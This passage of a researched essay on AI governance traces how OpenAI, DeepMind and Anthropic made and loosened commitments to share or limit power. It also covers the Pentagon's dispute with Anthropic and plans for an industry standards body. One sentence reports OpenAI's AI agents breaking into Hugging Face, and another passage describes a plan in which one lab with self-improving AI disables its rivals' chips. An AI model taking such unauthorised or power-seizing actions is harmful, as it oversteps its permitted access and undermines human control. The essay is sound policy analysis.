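Private ownership also makes AI harder to share. Governments had regulated telephone networks for decades before they built satellites, and the American government controlled every American rocket. But companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips that run them, so a government would have to buy, regulate or seize these before it could offer its allies a share. People who expect AGI soon have suggested encouraging foreign investors to buy shares in the existing companies, as a more practical option.

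Intelsat also left out the Soviet Union, the rival that the United States most feared. The Soviets set up their own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. Intelsat is therefore evidence that a leader will share with allies who can help it win, but gives little evidence of whether it would share with an opponent who might beat it. Hadshar acknowledges that bringing China into an AI project could reduce the danger of a race or a war, but thinks a small group of allies would be much easier to organise.

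America's allies may have more to bargain with in AI than they had in satellites. The most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could demand votes in return for continued supplies. But the satellite network needed working ground stations for as long as it carried calls, whereas a country that already had enough chips to build AGI might no longer need its suppliers. Hadshar lists as an unanswered question whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

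## OpenAI's founding promises, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limited its own power without asking its rivals for anything in return, whereas Intelsat's members negotiated limits on one another's power. When OpenAI made its first promises in 2015, it was a new research laboratory with far less money and staff than Google. By 2026 it was one of the leading AI developers and had revised or dropped most of those promises.

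### Fear of Google, then of one another

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' private emails, many of which became public when Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world. A month later he proposed five people to govern the nonprofit, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates. They would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what was good for the world. This would have kept advanced AI away from Google but given five unelected people a great deal of power.

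The founders worried most about DeepMind, a London laboratory Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building general AI would probably pass 10 percent, though perhaps not 50 percent, within two or three years. He told colleagues that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". That April, answering a journalist's question through an aide, he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to ensure that AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person".

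By 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another. According to OpenAI, they realised that year that computing power would cost billions of dollars, far more than donors were giving. They discussed adding a for-profit company, but disagreed about who would run it. In September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, and Greg Brockman, another founder, warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They also questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive. Futurism quotes their reminder that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

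Musk wanted either a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. In 2015 he had urged OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's count, he gave less than $45 million and others gave a little over $90 million.

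### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders, and its directors had a legal duty to pursue its mission of making AI benefit humanity. Altman told Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept full legal control.

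In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive because it no longer trusted him to be candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any employees who followed. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But the staff could leave, and Microsoft supplied the computing power, so the directors risked controlling a company with no employees. Joe Slovo had similarly warned the ANC in 1992 that it could win office without controlling the state. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

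The board complained about Altman's honesty but did not accuse him of a particular breach, so the episode is not a clean test of whether it could enforce the mission. The board also explained so little in public that employees had few reasons to take its side. Barry Weingast argues that citizens can restrain a ruler only if they agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, and OpenAI's staff and investors had no such agreement.

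### The attorneys general's terms

In late 2024 investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, as Gioino (2026) explains in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. That December OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. But it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated, because they supervise charities. After both pressed it to change course, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

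OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out what the states got in return for not objecting:

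- Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition of critics, points out that this right is not exclusive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets its own risk thresholds.
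- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

A San Francisco court would settle disputes under the California agreement, and neither side can end it alone. But the nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board may choose to give them up. California would then have three weeks' notice to decide whether to go to court, though it could not veto the board's choice itself.

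Much therefore depends on the nonprofit's eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took that role in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics also object to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director held shares. The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors, whereas Anthropic, a rival developer, gave a separate trust a say over its board.

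California seems willing to confront OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state attorney general's office opened an investigation. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that the state had sued, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

### From a profit cap to a shareholding

When OpenAI first took investors' money in 2019, it capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything more would go to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the cap would share the benefits of AI and reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for the sake of unlimited profit. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap would have shared money but not control of the technology.

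The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit 26 percent of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes reporting that the earliest investors' caps added up to about $100 billion. Suppose for simplicity that these were the only investors and that they would collect the full $100 billion before the nonprofit received anything.

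| Total profits to distribute | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9,900 billion | $2,600 billion |

Later investors had caps of their own, so the real break-even point would be higher than $135 billion. The nonprofit can also claim more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Still, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if its profits are enormous. The founders had worried most about enormous success, since a company that won the race for AGI might capture a large part of the world's wealth.

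The attorneys general did not defend the cap. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Her office hired financial advisers to check that the nonprofit got a fair deal, and California's consent also depended on the terms being financially fair to the nonprofit. These conditions protected the present value of the charity's assets, but a valuation in 2025 could easily give too little weight to a small chance of overwhelming success.

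### Microsoft's rights after AGI

OpenAI also promised that Microsoft, its main investor, would have no commercial rights to AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI's board would decide when it had achieved AGI.

The clause gave the two companies opposite interests in defining AGI. OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft could keep its access by insisting that AGI had not arrived. The 2018 definition, AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", was open to dispute. A 2023 agreement replaced it with a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could earn the earliest investors their full $100 billion. Under this test, a system powerful enough to cause widespread alarm would not count as AGI if it could not earn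 that much.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. By then the clause protected much less, because Microsoft had secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Willison concluded that this ended the clause.

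Unlike most of OpenAI's promises, the clause was part of a contract, and either company could have gone to court over it. But they could also rewrite it whenever both agreed. When they did, OpenAI became free to license its technology to others, and Microsoft gained certainty about what it would keep. The clause was meant to benefit the public, which was not a party to the contract and had no say when the companies bargained the clause away. Britain, by contrast, received information in return when it gave up its veto over the American atomic bomb in 1948.

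### The pledge to assist a rival

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a Charter promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development might become a race with too little time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

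This promise would apply only if OpenAI were losing, so it would not protect anyone from an OpenAI victory. It might make a rival's victory safer, because a leader that believed the promise would have one fewer competitor to race. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that stops racing receives a steady supply of technology from the leader. OpenAI asked for nothing specific in return, although it could have bargained over the case-by-case agreements.

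The pledge also left OpenAI to judge whether the condition had been met. It could decide that a rival was not careful enough, did not share its values or was more than two years from success. A company in a close race has a strong incentive to reach one of those conclusions.

On 26 April 2026, the day before the Microsoft clause ended, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a list of five principles that omits the pledge. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, yet the document doesn't mention the Charter or explain why the pledge is missing.

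The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, with the pledge intact. By then OpenAI (2026) was saying that the five new principles guided its work. It is too strong to say that OpenAI has withdrawn the pledge, but the company no longer includes it among the principles it says it follows.

The pledge may nevertheless have more legal force now than it did in 2018. California's agreement with OpenAI requires the company to publish the Charter, described there as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice lists the use of those principles among the commitments it secured. If OpenAI took the Charter down, California would have a straightforward complaint.

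Forcing OpenAI to assist a rival would be much harder. California's agreement explicitly requires publication, and a court might read the rest of the sentence as describing the Charter, not as creating a separate duty. The agreement refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, so the two sides could disagree about whether OpenAI may edit the text there. The 21-day notice rule applies to changes to the company's certificate of incorporation, which the agreement calls its "Delaware charter", and not to edits of the published Charter. Even if a judge found a duty to follow the pledge, OpenAI would have many defences because the trigger is vague, and competition law might restrict an agreement between two leading companies that one of them will stop competing. A rival could not sue under California's agreement, because only California and OpenAI are parties to it.

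### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for turning a charity he had funded into a business. By then he owned a competing AI company, xAI. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

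The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk promised to take the case to the federal appeals court for the region. The judge suggested that he would struggle there, because the deadline for his suit was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

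The case shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that erodes gradually. Musk insisted that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, and he lost on that question. OpenAI discussed a for-profit company in 2017, created one in 2019, took billions from Microsoft and restructured in 2025. Someone who objected at the first step might have had little harm to point to, but waiting until the last step risked missing the deadline to sue.

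OpenAI's lawyers also denied that there was a promise to enforce. One of them said in closing arguments that Musk had not shown any restrictions on his donations or any commitment by OpenAI to remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. They also argued that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports. Competition with DeepMind had become a reason to loosen the nonprofit's limits, although fear of DeepMind had been a reason to create the nonprofit in 2015.

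### Outside enforcers and OpenAI's own word

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who could agree to change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's directors and two attorneys general | The directors, if the attorneys general did not stop them | Survives in a revised form |
| Profit cap | The nonprofit's directors, with the attorneys general protecting its assets | OpenAI and its investors, if the nonprofit got a fair price | Replaced by shares in 2025 |
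| Limit on Microsoft's rights | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | Ended in April 2026 |
| Pledge to assist a rival | At first only OpenAI, and since 2025 perhaps the attorneys general | OpenAI, perhaps subject to the attorneys general | Missing from the new principles, though the Charter stayed online |

Nonprofit control survived best of OpenAI's promises, and outsiders with no financial interest in the company were most willing to defend it. Microsoft was also an outsider and had the legal power to enforce its contract, but that was not enough to protect the AGI clause, because Microsoft wanted it gone. The attorneys general had different incentives from the company and its investors, and could have delayed or blocked a restructuring that OpenAI badly needed to keep its funding.

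The states had most of their leverage in 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI still needed their consent. They now have to rely on meetings, notice and lawsuits. These may be enough to restrain a company that depends on courts to protect its contracts and property, but OpenAI will probably never again need the states' consent as much as it did then.

### Insurance, recruitment or conviction

Insurance theory fits the founders' situation in 2015 but not the promises they made. They expected Google to lead, so they had reason to want limits on whoever won. But their promises restricted only OpenAI, and a profit cap at OpenAI would have helped no one if DeepMind had won. To protect against DeepMind, they built a competitor. Brockman explained in March 2016 that many AI agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

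Insurance theory better explains relations among the founders. In 2017 none of them could be sure who would be in charge, and Sutskever and Brockman distrusted both Musk and Altman. A nonprofit board protected each of them against the others. Musk's position also changed as the theory predicts. He argued for spreading power widely when DeepMind seemed likely to win, then sought control of OpenAI when he had a chance of getting it.

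Recruitment explains the public promises well. Shortly before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI had offered its founding team salaries of $175,000, and Facebook had verbally offered one member about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch because it expected DeepMind to make counteroffers, but it still needed to offer something other than money. Musk agreed with Sutskever, who wrote privately in January 2016 that OpenAI would be right to share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful in the meantime "for recruitment purposes".

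The promises also weakened as OpenAI came to need money more than it needed idealistic researchers. It accepted investors in 2019 but capped their returns, then removed the cap in 2025 after newer investors had made their funding depend on restructuring. Keeping the promises had also become more expensive. In 2015 OpenAI had no profits to share and no AGI to keep from Microsoft, so it gave up almost nothing by making its promises. By 2025 the cap could have cost its investors hundreds of billions of dollars.

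Conviction probably mattered too. Altman proposed a nonprofit in his first private email to Musk on the subject, before he had an audience to impress, and Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk, their main donor, when they warned him about dictatorship. Altman still argues that nobody should control AGI alone, and in November 2026 he and Brockman proposed shared limits on AI in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Conviction can explain why the founders made promises that required little of them, but not why the company loosened those promises as they became harder to keep. Its influence also depended on who stayed, and both Musk, who left in 2018, and Sutskever, who left in 2024, were gone before OpenAI gave up the profit cap and the limit on Microsoft's rights.

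## Outside control at DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI kept its promise of nonprofit control largely because two attorneys general who had no financial stake in the company insisted on it. The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic tried to create a similar check by private agreement. DeepMind wanted a board that could stop its owner from controlling its most powerful technology, and Anthropic gave a trust the right to choose most of its directors.

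### DeepMind before and after the sale

In the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created and stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, which summarises a 2019 profile in *1843* magazine. The board's membership was secret, but all three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on it. If the rumour was right, the contract gave outsiders little power, because it kept control of AGI from Google's managers but left it with the founders who had just sold Google the company.

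The founders could get these terms because they still owned DeepMind, which Google wanted. DeepMind needed computing power and money, but it could have stayed independent, and press reports at the time named Facebook as another possible buyer. Google also gave up little by accepting the terms in 2014, when most people in the field thought AGI was far off.

After the sale, DeepMind relied on Google for its budget, and its founders could no longer take the company elsewhere. In 2018 Google's health division took over DeepMind's commercial health work, which led to fears about data privacy. The contract reserved control of a future AGI for the ethics board, but it didn't stop Google from taking over a useful existing product.

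DeepMind spent years negotiating for a stronger guarantee. Its founders suggested a nonprofit legal structure, arguing that no single company should control AI this powerful, according to The Verge Today, citing a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson. Google answered that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. In April 2021, co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. Fudzilla (2021) reports that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

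By then DeepMind was asking Google to give up control it had already paid for and offering nothing new in return. DeepMind's researchers could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but their threat would have been weaker, because Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff together and Google had a second AI research group.

Neither company has published the 2014 contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clause on AGI still applies. DeepMind's standing inside Google has continued to shrink. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has only the title of senior vice-president, which some employees took as a further loss of influence, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). If the clause still applies, Google's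 own employees would probably have to enforce it against the company.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it all of a new class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security and are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company.

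The Trust's right to choose directors grew in steps, as time passed and Anthropic raised money. The last step was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Raising money therefore gave the Trust power sooner, whereas OpenAI loosened its limits as it grew.

By October 2026 the Trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked this out from the company's certificate of incorporation. Ordinary shareholders had elected two founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected one more director. But one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, so its directors were only half of the sitting board, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The Trust could have given its directors a majority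 by filling the seat.

Stockholders can also change the Trust itself. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, with the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" in case the trustees acted against stockholders' interests. The required supermajority rises over time, which is a sensible response to the commitment problem because stockholders have more to gain from removing the Trust as the company's technology becomes more powerful.

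Outsiders cannot check what share of the vote stockholders now need to override the Trust. Loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that lets them do so, so the rule is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-compiled reference page, says that one of two routes to an override required 75 percent of voting power until November 2025. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike.

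On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, Anthropic, 2026). The registration had not taken effect when Anthropic (2026) announced it, so the terms were still proposals. Anthropic would have five classes of common stock, and the public could buy only one (*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg, 2026). Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describe how the filing would divide control.

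| Group | Power under the proposed terms | Financial stake in Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters, through a single Class F share | Yes |
| Employees | Can overrule the Trust together with the founders | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors, and takes charge once enough founders have left | No |
| Public investors | Class A shares, which carry too few votes to decide general matters | Yes |

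People with a financial stake could therefore overrule those without one. The Trust would protect the company's mission mainly from outside investors, who may well press for faster profits. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, and Anthropic will need a great deal of revenue to pay for them.

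The Trust would do much less to restrain the founders. Like the term limits that Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wrote in 1982, it would mostly bind later leaders. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees are suited to the job, because they look to him like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. One of them is Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve.

### The commitment to pause

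Anthropic had also promised to limit its own speed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted AI systems into levels of dangerous capability and required stronger safeguards at each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to stop training more powerful models if progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

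On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than binding the company in advance. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports, outside review of those reports and a safety roadmap. It puts the company's recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section.

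Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and he asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose four developers are equally likely to win the race, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if Anthropic wins and 20 percent if another developer wins. If all four race, the overall chance is 17.5 percent. If Anthropic pauses long enough to drop out and nobody else changes course, the chance rises to 20 percent. Anthropic's argument is correct on these assumptions. But if its pause led a rival to slow down or a government to step in, and the rivals' risk fell below 17.5 percent as a result, pausing would be safer.

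The argument also depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, and every developer is inclined to believe this about itself. If Anthropic's victory were as dangerous as anyone else's, dropping out would not raise the risk, and any good example it set would be a gain.

No outsider could hold Anthropic to the original pledge. The policy was voluntary, and the Trust's right to elect directors did not prevent the change. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy over the next three months. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its business plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

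### What rivals would get

DeepMind's ethics board and Anthropic's Trust both divide power inside one firm, and neither would give a rival a share of it. If Anthropic gained a decisive strategic advantage tomorrow, OpenAI and the Chinese government would have no vote on the Trust, no right to see the agreement that governs it and no claim on Anthropic's profits. Dividing power inside the firm could still make losing less frightening, because a company that answers to several groups is less likely to serve one person's ambitions. But a rival would have to trust directors it had no part in choosing.

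DeepMind's founders knew that Google would control the company after the sale, so they were not insuring against an uncertain result. They bargained for protection while they still could, much as South Africa's National Party did before an election it was certain to lose. But the ANC still needed its opponents' cooperation after it won, whereas Google owned DeepMind outright and employed its researchers.

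The Trust looks more like pre-commitment, in which the party in charge accepts limits to reassure everyone else. Anthropic's founders were running the company when they created the Trust, and a promise to put safety before profit was worth more to employees and the public if investors could not easily cancel it. The Trust may also be partly insurance, because the founders cannot know who will run Anthropic after them, and the proposed terms give the Trust the most power when the founders no longer have any.

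Uncertainty about winning the AI race played a clearer part in the end of the pause commitment, where it weakened restraint. Anthropic loosened a limit on itself because it feared falling behind, much as Popova found that insecure governments may interfere with courts more. The same fear also made common rules more attractive. In early 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Insurance theory predicts that closely matched rivals will want rules that bind them all, but a shared fear of catastrophe would also lead them to want such rules. Neither executive was offering to share what his company might win.

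### The Pentagon's demand

A state can also press a developer to give up its own limits. Anthropic sold its model, Claude, to the US military on terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, he met Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept the new wording.

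Anthropic refused on 26 February, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls this an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms, and notes that the military was then using Claude in its operations in Iran.

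The government's position has some merit. An army has good reason to worry about relying on a supplier that can alter its product or refuse a mission, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how to fight a war.

Two federal courts have reached different conclusions about the designations, because Hegseth's department issued them under two laws. On 27 August 2026 a district court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation against the company, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk.

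On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the full court had not announced whether it would take the case, and the September ruling stands until it does. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

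In the same week, Anthropic kept a promise even though doing so lost it a customer, and dropped another that might have made it lose the race. It could afford to lose the customer, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz's account. Conviction may explain why Anthropic held out against the Pentagon at all, but how much it stood to lose by keeping each promise helps explain why it kept only one.

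Google gave way in April 2026, signing a deal that lets the military use its technology. Several employees publicly said they had resigned over it. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had spent months trying to hold the laboratory to its commitment not to support autonomous weapons. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he asked many senior and respected people to act and nearly all declined. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Turner's resignation, claims that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google twelve years earlier on condition that nothing like this would happen. If so, the condition did not stop Google from signing the deal.

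The federal government penalised Anthropic for keeping two restrictions in a contract. A developer that promised foreign rivals a veto over its most advanced models could expect much stronger pressure from it to break that promise.

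## Offers to share or limit power in 2026: AI developers, Washington and Beijing

DeepMind's contract and Anthropic's Trust gave rival developers nothing to rely on if they lost the race. In the autumn of 2026, the leading developers began to discuss common limits with one another, and the American and Chinese presidents met twice and reached understandings on AI. None of the resulting agreements or proposals would give the loser a defined share of what the winner gets.

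### Altman's three outcomes

In mid-October Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely that people in the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. 龙 summarised the report in more detail for Chinese readers in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*.

Altman preferred an international organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The new organisation would enforce safety standards on AI developers, and every country building the most advanced models would have to cooperate. In May 2023, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed a similar agency that could inspect companies, require audits and track their use of computing power and energy.

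He called another outcome the "Demis" plan, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who suggested it about ten years ago. Under this plan, the main AI companies would merge or pool their results in a body like the physics laboratory CERN, and that body would supply new models to participating countries.

In the "Eliezer" plan, named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company would achieve recursive self-improvement first, with its AI systems building better successors. It would use the resulting wealth to take computing power away from everyone else, or "melt" its rivals' GPUs, the chips that train AI. Altman called this obviously bad and said he mentioned it only for completeness. Some employees heard a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures. But the plan also fairly describes what a company could do with a decisive strategic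 advantage.

An inspection agency would leave each developer in control of its own models, so a company that won while obeying the rules would have no obligation to share power with its rivals. The Baruch Plan of 1946 went further, since its international authority would have owned the most dangerous atomic plants. A merger could divide power, but as at Intelsat, that would depend on who had votes and what the votes covered. Altman, however, was describing the idea to his own employees and not making an offer that Anthropic or Google could accept.

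Altman also said that OpenAI needed to decide within a year which outcome to promote. An agency or a merger would require companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and he told staff that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. Three weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026) points out that companies are discussing a speed limit for AI, but none of them wants to be the first to slow down.

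### A standards body without a regulator

The developers have made more progress on common safety standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already privately discussing a standards body when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

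Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would also support independent evaluators working inside each company. The companies still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others.

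The AI companies based their plan for the authority on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join it and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they went ahead without it. They have not yet said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Unless they sign contracts giving it more power, it could do little to a disobedient member except expel it, which would hardly deter a company about to win the race.

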